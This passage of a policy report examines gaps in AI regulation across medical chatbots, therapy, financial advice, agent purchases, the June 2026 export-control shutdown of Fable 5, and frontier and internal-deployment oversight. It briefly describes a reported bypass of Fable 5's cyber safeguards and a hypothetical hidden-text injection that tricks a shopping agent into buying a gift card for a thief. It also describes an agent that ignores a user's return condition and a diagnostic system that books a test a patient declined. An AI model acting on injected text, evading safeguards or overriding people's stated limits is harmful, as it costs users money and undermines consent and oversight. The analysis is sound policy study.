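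The experiment tested only written instructions, on two models that are now old. A developer could also train a model differently or add a filter that blocks certain answers. Still, the experiment is good evidence against assuming that written instructions will keep a model within its legal category.

Users now see fewer reminders of that category. eMarketer describes research that found disclaimers in 26 per cent of AI answers to medical questions in 2022, but only 1 per cent in 2025.

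### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in the United States in January 2026. It uses the same model as ordinary ChatGPT, but users can connect their medical records and health apps. OpenAI evaluates it against criteria that doctors helped write, and presents it as a source of information, not a medical device.

These features make the case that ChatGPT Health has a medical purpose stronger than it is for the general product. Martin and Peile, writing for a Harvard health law centre, argue that its intended use already includes diagnosis from symptoms and that the FDA should step in. OpenAI can reply that helping people understand their records and prepare for appointments is useful and is not diagnosis. Both descriptions are plausible, because users can seek a diagnosis or prepare for an appointment in the same conversation.

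In the first independent safety test, researchers gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions, such as a friend playing down the symptoms. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in more than half of the emergencies. Its alerts about suicide also appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they planned to hurt themselves. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the tool also recommended too much care in 65 per cent of non-urgent cases.

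Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that the emergency figure came from only four of the 60 cases: two versions each of an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The 16 variations of each case produced 64 answers in total, 33 of which were not urgent enough. The test also made the tool choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions.

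Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases, without the variations, to six other models. The models recommended too little urgency in 17 per cent of answers under the original format, but in 50 per cent when they read a more natural message and replied in their own words. All the free-text answers that failed advised the patient to see someone the same day, which counted as too slow. The format had the opposite effect in a separate experiment on asthma, where Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 where it had to pick a letter.

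The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they did not show that it was safe. Other tests also give mixed results. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes recommended care that was not urgent enough. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* found that ChatGPT models may be good at spotting emergencies but are mostly unreliable at telling people when they can stay at home.

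A device maker that needs FDA clearance must convince the agency that its evidence fits the product's use. Outside researchers chose the test for ChatGPT Health, and they published their results after millions of people could already use the product. Regulators would also struggle to design a better test. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) points out that prompting and other adaptations can change a general model's behaviour so much that tests of the model alone are weak evidence of how it will behave in a particular use.

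The FDA began asking how to handle such problems in a discussion paper released on 18 August (FDA, 2026). Under the paper's approach, the FDA would judge a generative AI device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Software that explains a blood test to a nurse would rank low on both scales, and software that adjusts insulin doses by itself would rank high on both.

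*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. American states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so a device that practises medicine crosses the boundary between them. Any framework the FDA adopts will apply only to devices, so it would not cover a chatbot whose maker avoids giving it a medical purpose. The Chamber wants the FDA to state clearly that the framework is limited to devices.

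European law has a similar weakness. A maker can use disclaimers to argue that its chatbot has no medical purpose, and a chatbot that avoids the medical device rules this way generally avoids the AI Act's high-risk rules too. The EU has postponed those high-risk rules to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

As of June 2026, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the EU, Britain or Switzerland. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik suggest that the EU presume a medical purpose whenever software processes clinical-grade health data and gives personalised guidance, unless the maker proves otherwise. This presumption would probably cover ChatGPT Health when a user connects medical records, but not a chat in which a user only describes chest pain.

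### Therapy

Several American states restrict AI therapy directly. Since August 2025, Illinois has banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists there may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make treatment decisions. Nevada bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human. It also limits advertising and the sale of users' data.

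These laws work best against a product that is presented as a therapist. Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and a general chatbot might make no such claim even while discussing someone's panic attacks for an hour. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) argues that models which provide therapy-like functions should count as medical devices. That would close the loophole, but it might also make nearly every chatbot a device, because a general chatbot can comfort almost anyone. People who can't get an appointment with a therapist could then lose a chatbot they find helpful.

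Courts may decide whether professional licensing law applies to a chatbot's replies. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health problems. If a court agrees, a disclaimer in the terms of service will protect developers much less.

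### Money advice

British law separates information about investments from regulated advice. An explanation of how index funds work is information. A firm that tells a customer to put her savings into a particular fund is giving advice. It needs the FCA's permission to do this and must normally check that the fund suits her. If the advice is bad, she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Since April 2026, authorised firms with a new permission can also offer "targeted support", suggesting products designed for a group of similar customers without fully assessing each person.

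The FCA distinguishes between models deployed for financial advice and general chatbots, which can produce odd results. A bank's chatbot can't recommend a fund to an individual customer unless the bank meets the rules on advice, but a general chatbot can ask the same customer about her age, debts and savings and then name a fund without any regulatory permission.

In November 2025 the consumer group Which? reported asking several AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. The real limit is £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the mistake. A customer who followed their advice could break the tax rules, and the FCA warned that neither the ombudsman nor the national compensation scheme covers general AI tools.

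The bank's customer is better placed because the bank stays responsible for its software. It is still unclear what that requires of the bank's senior managers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see how AI developed. The committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need about AI that could harm customers.

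In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 generally covers anyone paid to advise others about securities. It exempts genuine publishers, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exemption to investment newsletters because they did not tailor advice to individual readers. A chatbot that recommends shares after asking about someone's income looks more like an adviser than a newsletter. But its developer can argue that subscribers pay for a general assistant rather than for investment advice, and the Act was written before one product could be both an assistant and an adviser.

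American regulators have mostly addressed the firms they already supervise. FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, warned them in its 2026 oversight report about AI agents that act beyond a user's authority or without human approval. Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the federal consumer finance agency withdrew its explanations of how this duty applies to complex models in May 2025, but that the law did not change.

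### One purchase by an AI agent

An AI agent can carry out a task in several steps, such as comparing shops, filling in forms and paying. Suppose Dana, who lives in Ohio, gives an agent her credit card details and asks it to spend up to $120 on running shoes from a shop that accepts returns. The agent misreads a web page and pays $115 to a shop that doesn't accept returns, and the shoes don't fit.

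A human assistant who ignored a condition in Dana's instruction might have to compensate her, because someone who acts for another person owes that person duties of care and loyalty. Software cannot owe these duties because it is not a legal person. A court might place them on the developer, but American law has not settled this, and developers commonly limit their liability in their terms.

If the developer secretly took a commission to favour this shop, the FTC could treat that as deception under its residual authority, a broad power that applies where no specific regime does. That authority is much less useful against an honest mistake about one pair of shoes.

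Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no human reviews it. Dana has therefore probably bought the shoes her software ordered. The Act lets people undo some of their own errors when dealing with a shop's automated system, but not errors made by their software. If the shop's chatbot had wrongly told her she could return the shoes, she would have a better claim against the shop. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statement about refunds.

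Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But Dana gave the agent her card to buy shoes, so the bank can argue that she authorised the payment. Debit card rules explicitly cover a customer who gives another person her card, and the bank can treat that person's payments as authorised until she tells it otherwise. Lawmakers were probably thinking of relatives and employees, and it is unclear how the rule applies to software or its developer.

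Dana could challenge the charge if the shop had sent the wrong shoes or none at all. But it sent what the agent ordered, so the bank may well side with the shop. That would leave her with a complaint against the developer, and few people would go to court over $115.

The outcome could be different if hidden text on a web page had tricked the agent into buying a gift card for a thief. Dana would have received nothing and could argue that she never authorised the purchase. The bank could reply that she had trusted the agent with her card. The thief would be legally responsible but might be impossible to find.

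### How far AI laws reach an agent's actions

The 2026 book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* scores six legal regimes and standards on how well they cover eight layers of an AI system. A score of 0 means no provision applies, 1 means indirect coverage or voluntary guidance, 2 means a general duty, and 3 means a specific and enforceable duty aimed at that layer. The four older layers, such as training data and the model, averaged 1.9. The four layers that matter most for agents (memory, the agent, its actions and feedback) averaged 1.0. Among these, the agent layer, which includes decisions about what authority to delegate, averaged 0.3, and the action layer 0.8.

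| Regime | Agent layer | Action layer | Average of the four agent-related layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| India's data protection law | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| China's AI rules | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| US federal and state law | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| US standards institute's AI framework (voluntary) | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

The sixth regime, an international management standard, also scored 1 on the agent layer. It too is voluntary, so none of the binding laws scored above zero on that layer. None of the six regimes requires authorisation for each action an agent takes.

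The scores are the book's own judgements, and averaging them treats the step from no rule to voluntary guidance as equal to the step from a general duty to a specific one. They also mostly cover AI, data and technology rules, while Dana's purchase involves contract and card law, which settles several of her questions, even if not in her favour. The American average of 0.5 therefore probably understates how much law applies to an agent that shops, though it is a better guide to how little of that law was written for agents.

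### Does a professional or firm stay accountable?

A common reply is that these tools need no special regulator, because whoever uses them remains responsible for the result. This approach works well in legal practice. In 2023 a federal court in New York used existing rules, which required lawyers to check their filings, to sanction lawyers who had filed citations invented by a chatbot. Lenders likewise remain responsible for their loan decisions, and therapists in Illinois remain responsible for treatment.

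In medicine, provider groups have urged the FDA to hold developers, rather than doctors, responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Doctors have an interest in avoiding liability, but the argument has merit. A doctor often cannot see why a model recommended one drug over another, whereas a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes. Making the doctor solely responsible also gives the developer less reason to fix the model's faults.

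The reply fails completely when no other person is involved between the software and the person it affects. The man with chest pain has no doctor in the conversation, and the saver who asks a general chatbot about funds has no adviser. Dana is the only human on her side of the purchase, so she is both the person in charge and the one who loses money.

Even a regulated device can act in ways its regulations don't cover. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic system that can order follow-up tests by itself in an Indian health centre with no doctor. The system books a test for a patient whose notes say she declines further testing. It complies with India's device rules, but none of them would have prevented the booking or ensured a record of why it happened. The state health department that set up the system would be responsible, if the patient could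 find out what had gone wrong.

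## Who oversees the frontier model itself?

A regulator of medical software or financial advice judges whether a particular use is safe, but some risks come from what a model can do, whoever uses it. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them. A bank supervisor can inspect the bank and the police can look for the thief, but neither decides whether the developer should have released the model.

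These risks are greatest with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American companies build most of the leading ones, and the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. In June 2026 the federal government nevertheless decided that two frontier models were too dangerous for foreigners to use, and it turned to export law to block their access.

### The June 2026 shutdown

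The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend their own software.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury secretary. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required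 a licence for any export or transfer of the two models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's understanding was that the reported technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

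The Commerce Department let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often.

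Anthropic had made promises in return, including early government access to its most capable future models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right in a letter to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. The company resumed business, but partly on terms it had negotiated privately with one department.

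### Is using a model an export?

In the simplest case, an export is a machine or a file that a company sends abroad. American law also counts some transfers inside the country. If a company releases controlled technology to a French citizen in Boston who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to France. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter, without consulting the public first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often done this to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never with such a broad order.

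A model that runs on the developer's own servers fits these rules badly. Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to correct a program. She gets back a corrected program, but the model's weights, the learned numbers that someone with enough computing power could use to run a copy, stay on the developer's servers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling access to Fable a "release" of the model's technology is a considerable stretch. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

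The department could reply that repeated use does reveal something. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable 5's abilities this way without ever seeing its weights, and Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories do this. The essay answers by comparing the model to ordinary software. The deemed export rules cover source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the rules still don't treat sharing object code as a controlled release. That is a good argument about the existing rules, though distillation may be a bigger practical problem than reconstructing source code.

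Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might try to control:

| What the foreign person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| The weights, for example as an engineer at Anthropic | Probably, because the weights are the technology itself |
| An answer that helps with a cyberattack | Arguably, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled tools |
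| Any answer at all | Unclear, because export law has not traditionally covered remote use of software |

A ban on every answer would be easier to defend if Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones, but the company and the government disagreed about whether they could. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners using controlled American technology remotely. The House presumably passed it because existing law did not clearly cover such use.

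The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country. A court might have asked the department to explain the difference. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The lawsuit did not settle whether hosted access is an export.

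### A law stretched to fit

The FCA thought for long periods that it might have power over Football Index but did not use it, whereas in June 2026 the Commerce Department used a power it may not have had. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes a mismatch between rules for separate transfers of an identifiable item and a service that is always available.

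Stretching a law to cover a new product also means using that law's categories. Export law sorts people by nationality, so the letter barred a hospital in Lyon from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal. In practice everyone lost access, because Anthropic could not tell users apart by nationality. The letter also set no standard for how secure the model had to be, so other developers had to guess what might trigger a similar order. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, expects more "ad hoc legal contortions" unless Congress passes a framework.

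The government had a case for acting quickly. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the technique could produce a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused. The title of a Dawn article, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, gives another official concern. If the danger was real, the department could hardly spend months consulting on a new rule. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the argument for stopping the exports first and settling the technical questions later. An attack could not be undone, unlike a three-week loss of access to the model.

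The public evidence suggests that this danger was small. Anthropic reports that less capable models found the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, an attacker lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. But these were Anthropic's own tests, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic also says government testers examined its safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

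Speed also left little time to check the claim. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the action had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported in July. Rasser says it is still unclear whether any third party validated Amazon's finding.

Some observers suspected retaliation. Thomas and colleagues report that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company ruled out using its models for weapons that act without human control or for mass surveillance inside the United States. A federal judge struck down that label in August, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The ruling does not show why the Commerce Department acted in June.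 OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company affected. OpenAI's delay did not require a licence rule, and it would be even harder for a court to review.

### What the federal government has in place

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary system. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide when a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models. The June letter did not formally contradict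 this, because it relied on export law, but Anthropic still needed a licence.

The order makes the NSA director responsible for deciding, after consulting others, whether a model with cyber abilities near the threshold is covered. But the threshold applies only to cyber abilities. A model could be poor at hacking and still help someone design a dangerous biological virus, and the order makes no one responsible for deciding whether that model should be covered.

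The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other weaknesses. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find a problem. The order also relied on existing budgets, so it was unclear how agencies would pay for some of the work.

The administration later produced a framework for frontier models but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the document, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could affect safety testing, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. When a framework is unpublished, a developer may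 know exactly what officials expect of it, but nobody else can check whether those officials are doing their job.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the government's main tester of AI models. Rasser reports that it has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI has about 30 staff and depends on these agreements because it has no power to make a developer hand over a model or to stop a release.

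ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later. The head of its parent institute is now acting director. CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

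Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. The arrangement makes it harder to know who is accountable for a test result, because the Commerce Department is still formally in charge. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without explaining how the government would monitor it.

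The FTC has no special authority over frontier models, but its residual authority over unfair and deceptive practices covers their developers, and it can compel companies to answer questions. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

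This authority works best against broken promises. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities and then skips the tests, the FTC can call that deceptive. The agency has less to enforce if the company makes fewer promises. Its power over unfair practices is wider but concerns injury to consumers, a category that does not easily fit an attack on a power grid.

### Rival bills in Congress

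Members of Congress have proposed quite different bodies to oversee frontier models. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) describes three of the bills. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) mentions a fourth bill, from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

| Bill | Who would be in charge | Main power | Progress |
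|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Slow or halt frontier models | Introduced in the House |
| Senator Kennedy's "kill switch" bill | Private actors | Use an emergency switch that developers must install | The Senate blocked it in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department and independent auditors | Regulate frontier models | Introduced in the House |
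| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Demand code, data and weights, and bar the release of models that do not comply | Referred to a Senate committee |

In early October, Congress was still debating which approach to take. Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The choice of agency would affect which risks get attention. Homeland Security already runs the federal cybersecurity agency, so it would probably notice a model that could hack into hospitals sooner than one that gave dangerous advice to lonely teenagers. The FRONTIER Act's supporters argue that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Fidler and Kristoffersen warn that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices.

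The Commerce Department houses both CAISI and the export control bureau, which would make coordination easier. But it also promotes American business, and the Minerals Management Service handled a similar conflict of interest badly before the Deepwater Horizon spill. The Department of Energy oversees laboratories with experience protecting nuclear secrets, which would help if developers had to hand over weights. Under Kennedy's bill, people outside government would control the switch, and if they worked for the developer, they would lose money whenever they used it.

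### What the EU and California can require

The European Union and California have each named a body to receive information about frontier models. The EU's is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, but a developer that does not sign the code must still show that it meets the Act's requirements.

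California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and imposes the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They send incident reports and confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general enforces the law.

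| | EU AI Office | California |
|---|---|---|
| Information before or at release | A detailed report on the model's risks and safeguards, under the code | A public report on the model |
| Incidents | Reports of serious incidents throughout the model's life | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Power to investigate | Can demand documents and evaluate the model itself | No routine power to test the model |
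| Power to stop a model | Can restrict or withdraw it from the EU market | None under SB 53 |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so it could not use them during the June episode. If they had been in force, the office could have asked Anthropic for the Amazon report, tested Fable 5 and, if it found a serious risk, ordered Anthropic to reduce it or withdraw the model in Europe. Anthropic would have known in advance which law applied and could have challenged the decision in court. These powers fit the case much better than an export licence, though the office might still have misjudged the evidence.

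California could have done very little, since SB 53 is mainly a way for the state to find out what developers are doing. A way past a model's safeguards that has not hurt anyone probably does not count as a "critical safety incident" under the law, so Anthropic might not even have had to report it. The fines are also small. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million per violation in California.

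New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly identical provisions but adds a register. Large developers must file a statement with the state's financial regulator before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours.

### Models that never leave the company

The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models at work. This restricted internal deployment, a company's use of its own model, but the restriction was based on the employee's nationality, not on what the model was doing. Most AI rules apply when a developer releases a product, and a company may use its most capable model for months before then.

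Internal models can also be riskier than public ones. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. An internal model may be able to change the company's code or start training a new model, while the public can usually only send messages to a chatbot. Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act as they stood in January 2026, and found three structural gaps in how they deal with these risks.

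**It is often unclear whether the rules apply.** SB 53 requires a large developer to review its risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively internally", but does not define the phrase. If 50 engineers try out a model in January and 2,000 rely on it by June, the company has to decide when use became extensive. The federal bill has a more serious problem because it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. The developer would still owe the government information about an internal model, but the ban on deploying a noncompliant model would not apply.

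The EU's position is better, though untested. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and an explanatory passage suggests such use can bring the underlying model under the rules. Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt. Kwon and Casper think a model that speeds up commercial AI development should not qualify for this exemption, but a company might well describe that work as research.

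**The model can change between assessments.** This problem resembles licensing inertia, although the model has no licence. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a summary of internal risks every quarter, and the company largely decides which changes in between are big enough to disclose. For example, a company might treat any improvement below 5 per cent as minor while its model gets 2 per cent better at breaking into computer systems every week. After 12 weeks the model would be about 27 per cent better (1.02¹²), although each update was well below the company's limit. The EU code should catch this sooner because it requires a new assessment when a model's abilities or tools change materially, but the developer is again the first to judge what is material.

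**Regulators may not know that the model exists.** An internal model attracts almost none of the complaints, news reports and independent tests that a public one does. Under the federal bill, the Department of Energy could demand a developer's code and weights, but it would first have to know which company to ask. New York's register would help, though it lists developers and not the models they use internally. In the EU, developers must submit the detailed report on a model when they place the model on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures.

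The paper is a reading of legal texts, most of them too new for a court to have interpreted. It does not show that an internal model has caused harm because of these gaps. Closing them also has drawbacks, because reports about unreleased models would contain valuable trade secrets, and a rule that covered every experiment could slow useful research, including safety research.

Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a model does inside the company, such as whether it has access to sensitive systems or staff rely on its work. That would target the risk well, but regulators would depend on the company to report honestly. A limit on how much computing power a company may use to run an unassessed model would be easier to check, but how heavily a model is used doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is.

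For now, regulators may depend on employees to tell them when a company's account of an internal model is wrong. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. The protection does not extend to every engineer who uses the model, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent.

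## What has closed such gaps?

Most attempts to close gaps between regulators are recent, and few have produced much evidence. The longest record comes from American medicine, where products often combine a drug with a device. A coronary stent, for example, is a small mesh tube that holds an artery open, and many stents also release a drug to stop the artery narrowing again. The FDA has separate centres to review drugs, devices and biological products such as vaccines, and a drug-releasing stent could go to either the drug centre or the device centre. In 2002 Congress told the FDA to create an Office of Combination Products to settle such cases.

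### Tie-break rules for medical products

A tie-break rule set in advance assigns a borderline product to one regulator or regime. The FDA's rule, in eCFR's *Designated agency component*, depends on a product's "primary mode of action", the action that contributes most to its overall therapeutic effect. A drug-coated stent works mainly by holding the artery open, so the device centre leads the review and consults the drug centre about the coating. A wafer that a surgeon leaves in the brain to release a cancer drug works mainly through the drug, so the drug centre leads.

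When nobody can say which mode of action matters more, the FDA chooses the centre that already handles combination products raising similar questions of safety and effectiveness. If there are no such products, it chooses the centre with the most expertise in the most significant questions. For example, the drug centre would probably lead on a contact lens that corrects sight and also releases a glaucoma drug, because only the lens is routine. These rules assign every combination product to a centre, though the choice may be debatable.

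A company that is unsure how its product will be regulated can send the FDA a request for designation, in which it must recommend an answer. If the FDA doesn't reply within 60 days, the company's recommendation becomes final under the U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs* title. The FDA can then change it only with the company's written consent or for public health reasons based on scientific evidence. This gives officials a strong reason to reply on time, since companies will tend to recommend the easier route to market. Even if the FDA misses the deadline, the company still needs whatever clearance or approval the product's category requires before selling it.

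Companies can also ask for informal feedback, which has no statutory deadline. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* gives figures for both routes in the year to September 2024:

| | Formal requests | Informal requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 48 | 82 |
| Not accepted because information was missing | 34 | 36 |
| Answered, including some from earlier years | 11 | 39 |
| Answered within 60 days | 11 (100%) | 29 (74%) |
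| Median time to answer | 60 days | 45 days |

Officials seem to meet the formal deadline, but they use nearly all the time it allows. Informal answers usually come sooner, though a quarter took more than 60 days. The comparison is rough because formal requests are limited to 15 pages, while informal ones can include much more.

The 60 days start only when the FDA accepts a request as complete, and it turned back 71 per cent of the formal requests it received that year. A slow agency could avoid its deadline by rejecting requests as incomplete, though nothing in the figures suggests that the FDA does this. Incomplete requests were already common in 2017, when the FDA did not accept, or companies withdrew, nearly 87 per cent of requests, according to Medtech Insight's *More Guidance Coming On Common Combo Product Designation Mistakes*. The equivalent figure for 2024 was 81 per cent.

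Few products need a formal ruling. Companies submitted 645 original applications for combination products in the same year, and the centres consulted one another 1,162 times, including 704 times when the drug centre asked the device centre for help. An outside assessment in 2020 found the FDA's practices fundamentally sound and suggested mostly minor improvements. It examined how the agency handled these products, not whether patients were safer as a result.

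Companies that appeal a decision can wait much longer than 60 days. Medtech Insight's *Combination Product Designations At US FDA Need Faster Appeals, Petition Says* describes an applicant whose appeal had been pending for 18 months. Some have gone to court. In 2012 and again in 2014, the French company Prevor persuaded a federal judge to send back the FDA's finding that Prevor's wash for chemical splashes worked mainly as a drug.

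*Genus Medical Technologies v. FDA* (2021) was a bigger setback for the agency. Genus sold barium sulfate, which patients swallow so that their organs show up on an X-ray. The FDA accepted that the product met the legal definition of a device but claimed the agency could choose to regulate it as a drug. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the FDA had to regulate any product meeting the device definition as a device, unless it was a combination product. In December 2022 Congress amended the law so that such imaging agents count as drugs. The FDA had in effect made its own rule for choosing between the two categories, and needed Congress to make it valid.

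### The European rule of doubt

Since 2004, the European Union's medicines directive has required that if a product could be both a medicine and something else, such as a food supplement, the stricter medicines law applies in cases of doubt. The CFTC's exclusive authority settled the index participations case in a similar way.

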